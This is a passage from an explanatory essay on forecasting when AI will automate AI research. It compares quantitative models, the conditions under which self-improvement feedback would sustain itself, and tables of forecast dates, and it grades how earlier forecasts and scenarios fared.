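Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs to all three methods and all three use the same equations for compute and research. The group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admits that it may have leaned towards confirming its existing views.

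The forecasters still adjust the model's results. With Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The group ran the model again in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa at METR thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated to understand or trust. It has 33 parameters, and changing one of them, the $r$ that titotal had criticised, could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. The example with 10.7 doublings helps to explain why. An AC needs 2.3 tenfold increases in effective compute if each doubling takes 10% less than the last, and 5.9 if each takes 10% more. Compute will probably also grow more slowly in the 2030s, which would delay the later dates further.

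Kwa's alternative, published by METR in February 2026, leaves out time horizons and research taste and has eight parameters. It has two core equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1+\left(E_{half}/(C S)\right)^{v}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is now the fraction of all AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating 90% of the tasks has the same effect as having ten times as many people. The second equation describes an S-shaped curve. $E_{half}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the fraction rises from there.

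For a worked case, take values near the middle of Kwa's ranges. AI does 40% of the work in January 2026, and software efficiency is growing fivefold a year. Set $\alpha=0.2$, $\zeta=0.7$, $\beta=0.65$ and $v=1/3$. With that $v$, going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 20-fold increase in effective compute. Following Kwa, staff double and compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029. After that, staff grow 10% a year and compute about doubles. Solving the equations in half-year steps gives these values for each January:

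| Year | Share of research AI can do | Equivalent increase in human labour | Yearly growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 1.7x | 5.0x |
| 2027 | 60% | 2.5x | 4.3x |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.4x | 4.2x |
| 2029 | 88% | 8.5x | 4.2x |
| 2030 | 94% | 15x | 3.2x |
| 2031 | 96% | 27x | 2.9x |
| 2032 | 98% | 48x | 2.7x |
| 2033 | 98.8% | 83x | 2.7x |

AI would automate 95% of the work, where labour is worth 20 times as much, in mid-2030, and 99% in about May 2033, a little after Kwa's median of 2032. Raising $v$ to 1/2, so that going from 50% to 73% takes a sevenfold increase in capability, brings the 99% date forward to the spring of 2030. The date therefore shifts by three years depending on how much capability it takes to automate more of the work, and there is very little evidence about that. In Kwa's own tests, $v$ and $\beta$ mattered most.

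Software progress slows in this example even though AI does more and more of the research. This is because labour has a small exponent, ideas get harder to find, and compute grows more slowly after 2029. Automation keeps progress fast for longer, but doesn't make it faster than in 2026.

Kwa made several assumptions that push the predicted date of automation later, including that AI never does all the work and that no amount of progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. Kwa also assumed that unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with few researchers, which moves the date earlier. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

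That is a strong conclusion for a model Kwa built in about 15 hours from educated guesses. Kwa also took much of the structure from the AI Futures Model, so similar dates from the two are only partly independent evidence. The model can hardly be tested on past data, because AI did little research before 2025. It is useful mainly for showing that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on superexponential time horizons or on AI with superhuman taste.

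### When the feedback sustains itself

In all these models, AI helps to improve AI. Whether this process could keep accelerating without more people or chips is a separate question, which matters more for what happens after a SAR than for when an AC arrives.

In Kwa's equations, when software efficiency rises by 1%, harder ideas slow its growth by $\beta$ percent, while AI taking over more tasks speeds it up by $\alpha v f$ percent. The feedback sustains itself only if the speedup outweighs the slowdown. In the worked case, the speedup is at most 0.07% and the slowdown is 0.65%. Even the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give a speedup of 0.23% and a slowdown of 0.3%, so the feedback never sustains itself. Automation can still reach 99% because compute keeps growing.

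The corresponding test in the AI Futures Model is whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, ignoring the model's upper limits on taste. In December 2025, 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings passed this test. In the median simulation, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general condition that forecasters can compare with data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This requires

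$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. It is low if ideas quickly get harder to find, because research effort then has to grow a lot to sustain the same progress. The other two factors are elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

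Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the first factor is 1. They measure capability with the ECI, which rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. This makes $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ about 6.5 in the formula's units, so the remaining factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means a model one ECI point better than the last would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

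For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported in the spring, each point has added

$$4^{1/16}-1\approx 9\%$$

This estimate is below the threshold, and it is probably still too high. If the true gain is 2x, each point has added only 4%. Research also needs compute, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity does.

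The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the 9% figure but above the 4% one. The result depends on uplift and algorithmic progress, which outsiders know only within a factor of two or three.

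An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise. If uplift above 1x doubles every 3.5 months and the ECI gains 15 points a year, one more point raises uplift by about 8% when it is 2x, 12% when it is 4x, and close to 16% when it is very large. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, the increase never exceeds about 11%. These percentages err on the high side because they treat coding uplift as if it applied to all research. But they show how feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough without a sudden break in the trends.

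It could also weaken again, for example because compute for experiments is limited. Economists have tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research, but their results are inconclusive.

Another reason is that AI may improve only some algorithms. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, total efficiency only about doubles, and further gains depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a burst of discoveries might make little difference until the company has more chips.

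They also separate the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress on the narrow ones could speed up alone, because a computer can check whether an algorithm runs faster but can't easily check most other work. That would bring a SAR much closer without bringing TED-AI much closer. But a system built to improve training could discover how to learn from much less data, which might then improve the broad abilities too.

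More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make AI still more capable. This feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not, but it is slower because data centres have to be built.

Two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, summarised the work in a July note for METR (2026). They call the calibration a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

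AI companies could measure that link. The best method would be to randomly assign models of different strengths to research teams and compare what the teams achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier way to learn how much limited compute slows research, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

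## How the methods' dates compare and how earlier forecasts fared

Until AI companies run such experiments, forecasters can check a date against dates from other methods and against how earlier forecasts fared. Most of the dates below are medians or central estimates. The coding-uplift and time-horizon rows are simple extrapolations.

| Method | Date of forecast | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
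| Coding uplift, starting from Anthropic's staff survey, Kokotajlo's estimate or METR's second trial | August 2026 | AC | May 2027, May 2028 or May 2029 |
| Time horizon of one work-year, doubling every 3.6 months | November 2026 | AC | May 2029 |
| AI Futures Model, as adjusted by Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland | August 2026 | AC | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | November 2026 | SAR | July or September 2027 |
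| Uplift gained per ECI point | November 2026 | SAR | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | November 2026 | SAR | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | November 2026 | SAR | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7x acceleration | November 2026 | SAR | February 2027 |
| METR's eight-parameter model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
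| Cotra's compounding acceleration | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year |
| Sentinel's forecasters | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | 2031 |
| Revenue reaching $100 trillion | December 2025 | Roughly TED-AI | End of 2031 |
| LEAP's expert panel | May 2026 | AGI | About 2057 |
| Survey of machine-learning researchers | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |

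Much of the spread in dates comes from forecasting different milestones, since an AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people is far harder to achieve than an AC. When the forecast was made also matters. Most of the SAR dates are earlier than most of the AC dates, even though a SAR must qualify as an AC and so can't arrive first. All the SAR forecasts were made after METR's assessment of Anthropic, and most of the AC forecasts were made before it.

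### The November 2026 update

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that a SAR would arrive before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later. Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. They said that they had hurried because the matter was urgent and that the modelling might contain errors.

Their research-taste method extends the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line until AI has the taste a SAR needs. Although it assumes that automation gives research no further boost, it forecasts a SAR in 2027 because the recent rate is well above the old one. The forecast month is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

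Another method uses how much each extra point on the ECI adds to AI's help with research. If AI is now speeding up progress as much as METR thinks, recent points must have added more than earlier ones. Extending that rise in a straight line gives December 2027 if staff have reported their uplift accurately. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speedup happened within twelve months, so the rise is steeper and the date is July 2027. A toy model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, and so a SAR in 2027, but only by assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

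The earliest date, February 2027, is the median SAR date from a filtered set of AI Futures Model runs. The group normally runs the model many times, drawing the inputs from each forecaster's ranges, and uses all the runs. In November it used the same ranges but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x that month. In the median run it kept, AI already matched a typical researcher's taste in September 2026, which is better taste than the straight-line method usually assumes. The full model also lets automation speed up progress further.

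The group then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. This made the SAR date later, because most runs that passed the November filter were growing faster than the May estimate allows. With the November figure fixed at 1.7x, a higher figure for May means slower growth in between. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months raises the gain above 1x from 0.2 to 0.7, a doubling every 3.3 months. Starting from 1.1x would require a doubling every 2.1 months.

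The main weakness of filtering is that it treats the 1.7x figure as a fact. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. Suppose METR's findings were five times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7x as they would be if it is lower. The odds would rise to 5 to 24, a probability of 17%. To reach an even chance, someone who trusted the model would need evidence at least 24 times as likely if the figure is that high. Outsiders can't easily judge whether METR's evidence is that strong, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

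Lifland and colleagues more or less hold the reasonable view that the model didn't deserve that much trust. They looked for what it had got wrong but came to no firm conclusion. If the model's equations caused the surprise, the February date is also in doubt, because the filtered runs use the same equations. The group's overall forecasts are less extreme than the filtered model's. The group considers a SAR likely at some point in 2027 and gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

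### How much agreement between methods is worth

Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same AC date in August, but his guesses at their inputs were not independent. Someone who thinks AI is advancing quickly will tend to choose a high present uplift, a short required time horizon and a low revenue threshold.

Kokotajlo's colleagues Halstead and Lifland used the same equations and the same three methods with their own inputs and adjustments, and their medians were 14 and 26 months later than his. These gaps are much larger than the differences between Kokotajlo's own dates under the three methods. The agreement among his dates is therefore mostly evidence that his beliefs are consistent with each other.

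Most of the November methods also rely on data about the same company, either METR's estimate of its pace or what the company and its staff report about themselves. If the six methods' errors have a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, the formula for correlated opinions implies that they count as about 1.3 independent methods. The correlation would have to be very low for the six dates to count as close to six independent pieces of evidence.

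Tadepalli argues that evidence from other companies, which may be more independent, looks less dramatic. Google DeepMind's published results on automating research resemble OpenAI's more than METR's picture of Anthropic. DeepMind also closed much of the gap between its public models and its rivals' within about six months, although many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped seeing it as a serious competitor. If progress now depended on having better internal models, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. This evidence is modest because DeepMind's internal models may still lag, but none of the November methods uses it.

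### Where the measurements conflict

The dates in the table's first row span two years mainly because timed work and self-reports give such different estimates of uplift. METR's trials probably underestimate uplift and staff surveys probably overestimate it, for largely undisputed reasons. Averaging the two would not help, because nobody knows how large either error is.

Staff estimates also depend heavily on the question asked. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff said in October that AI made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had used a more cautious 7x to explain METR's findings. He calculated that, under the square-root rule for headcount, working 7 times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many staff, which implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

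When OpenAI asked its researchers about a trade of this kind, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. If 60% of the staff with the new AI can do as much as the full staff with GPT-5.2, the new AI is equivalent to 1.67 times the headcount, or a speedup of about 1.3x. This leaves out GPT-5.2's own contribution. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the engineering speedup at the start of 2026, soon after GPT-5.2 came out, at about 1.4x. Multiplying the two gives a combined speedup of roughly 1.8x.

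With a doubling time of five months, an AC would arrive in February 2027 if uplift were 12x in October 2026, and in September 2028 if it were 1.8x. The companies differ, and neither figure is for coding alone, but much of the 19-month gap probably comes from the difference between asking people what they would give up and asking how much faster they feel. Asking what they would give up seems better, because it measures value rather than speed.

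Estimates based on code volume and on finished software also conflict. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5x from Anthropic's code records, whereas releases by ordinary GitHub developers rose only 1.3x. Starting from these figures in August 2026, again with a five-month doubling time, gives an AC in February 2028 and February 2029 respectively. Both uplift figures could be right, since Anthropic's engineers had better models and fewer obstacles to using their code. A forecaster interested in an AC at Anthropic should give more weight to the first figure, after discounting it for padding. The second is more relevant to how soon automated coding would have effects outside AI companies.

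### How forecasts from 2025 turned out

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except company leaders had expected too little progress, though AI researchers did better than superforecasters and the public. Todd suggests that reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
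| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

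Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

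Todd traces the low forecasts to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gained two points may soon gain ten.

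The record is less one-sided for programming. Epoch AI scored a survey from early 2025 in which people predicted benchmark results for the end of that year. The median prediction was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for the research problems in RE-Bench. It was 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. On SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to an engineer's job than FrontierMath, respondents expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

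Eighteen months of results also provide less evidence about forecasters' skill than the number of questions suggests, because all the questions depended on how fast AI improved over the same period. When progress is fast, the people who expected the most progress look skilful on every question. Company leaders' good scores may reflect insight, or a habit of optimism that happened to suit the period. The revenue result is less certain than the others because of the October report that OpenAI was earning much less than people believed.

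### Misses by individual forecasters

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range from 15 hours (the 20th percentile) to 40 (the 80th). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

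The reports from November put recent models' time horizons at about 40 hours, or a working week. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of the March revision. METR changed its tasks in between, so neither forecast can be tested cleanly, but the January forecast may turn out to be no worse than the March one, since forecasters can easily overcorrect after a surprise.

Ryan Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, he looked back on arguments for very fast progress that had seemed fairly convincing and that might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

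In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by 1.15x to 1.2x. Seven months later, the AI Futures Project derived 1.7x from METR's assessment. Greenblatt's estimate may still have been accurate when he made it, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x over that time means the gain doubled about every four months, close to the rates that forecasters already assumed for uplift. Greenblatt has since become more bullish about some kinds of work. In a later post for Redwood Research, he expected AI to reach a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, he expected a horizon of hours or days.

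### Grading a scenario

A detailed scenario can serve as a forecasting method in its own right. Its authors write down what they expect month by month, wait, and measure how fast events are moving along the predicted path. If the scenario has some quantity reaching a level after six months and it actually takes nine, the pace is 0.67x. If $t_0$ is the date of publication, $t_s$ the date of an event in the scenario and $p$ the pace so far, the event should really happen at

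$$t = t_0 + \frac{t_s - t_0}{p}$$

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast overall as predicted. Most of the events it described were on schedule. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, and it starts 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

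The results behind the overall figure vary widely. The score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's widely shared graph. No run of the model had produced that curve.

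The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. By August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. At a 75% pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027.

Kokotajlo counted this as a fourth method that roughly agreed with his other three. But the grade is partly an average of how time horizons, uplift and revenue have done, so it reuses the evidence behind those methods. The formula also assumes that the pace will hold. Up to early 2027, the scenario mostly extends existing trends, so a good grade on that part is only weak evidence about the more dramatic part that begins when AI takes over research.

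The most important quantity in the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the earlier gradings it was furthest behind schedule, largely because the authors had decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote *AI 2027*. In November, however, they calculated that a 1.7x speedup is five months ahead of the scenario. Taken literally, that would move the scenario's SAR from August to March 2027. The estimate went from well behind to well ahead in three months, which means the speedup was poorly measured before November and possibly still is.

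An older scenario, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a longer record. It predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then become agents, and it predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024. Nardo finds that its technical claims held up, but most of its claims about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Kokotajlo has acknowledged, for example, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

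### Frequent revisions

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later since *AI 2027* came out. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians where they published them.

| Forecast made | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
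| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

In November both thought a SAR, and therefore an AC, would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Over three months, Lifland had moved his date for an AC at least two years earlier.

The group's dates moved later mostly because of its December model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced. They moved earlier again after new AI models stayed on the faster trend, which led the AI Futures Project in April 2026 to cut its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). The project also gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies kept predicting early automation when they could have backed down.

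If METR is right about Anthropic, the December model's biggest correction was in the wrong direction. It lowered the expected speedup from partly automated research, and eleven months later that speedup surprised the group. Replacing the old model was still sensible because it contained real errors, including the bug that titotal's critique uncovered, but fixing errors doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

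Probability theory offers a rough test of whether revisions reflect learning or noise. Suppose a forecaster gives some fixed event a probability $p$ and revises it until the outcome is known. If every revision is justified by new information, the squares of the changes should add up, on average, to

$$p(1-p)$$

If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates rationally, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and then to 80% has already reached 0.27 before learning the outcome. One such path proves little, but a person whose forecasts often move this much is overreacting.

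Correcting errors in the group's time-horizon model lowered its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. That change alone used a quarter of the allowance for revisions, though it reflected almost no news about AI. For a reader, revisions like this are noise, because they come from the forecaster's tools and could have gone either way.

The three revisions of 2026 look different. All three went in the same direction, and each responded at least partly to new measurements. A run of changes in one direction suggests that each was too small, since noise would tend to produce reversals. Mowshowitz makes this criticism of November's updates in general, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, and that people who changed their minds only when METR confirmed it were correcting an earlier mistake. Mowshowitz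 also worries that some have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were still no SAR by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli thinks people have already overreacted, and calls their updates suspiciously asymmetric. METR's assessment changed many minds within days, although OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's recovery suggest that AI has a smaller effect on research. On this view, forecasts have moved earlier because of which evidence gets attention. Both criticisms could be right, since forecasters could have updated too slowly until October and too quickly in November.

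The group's latest forecast will be easier to check than its earlier ones. Half of the filtered runs have a SAR by February 2027, and the simple extrapolations reach one by mid-2028 at the latest. If the acceleration is real and growing at the rate these methods require, another assessment of Anthropic in the spring of 2027 should show progress at well over twice the old pace.
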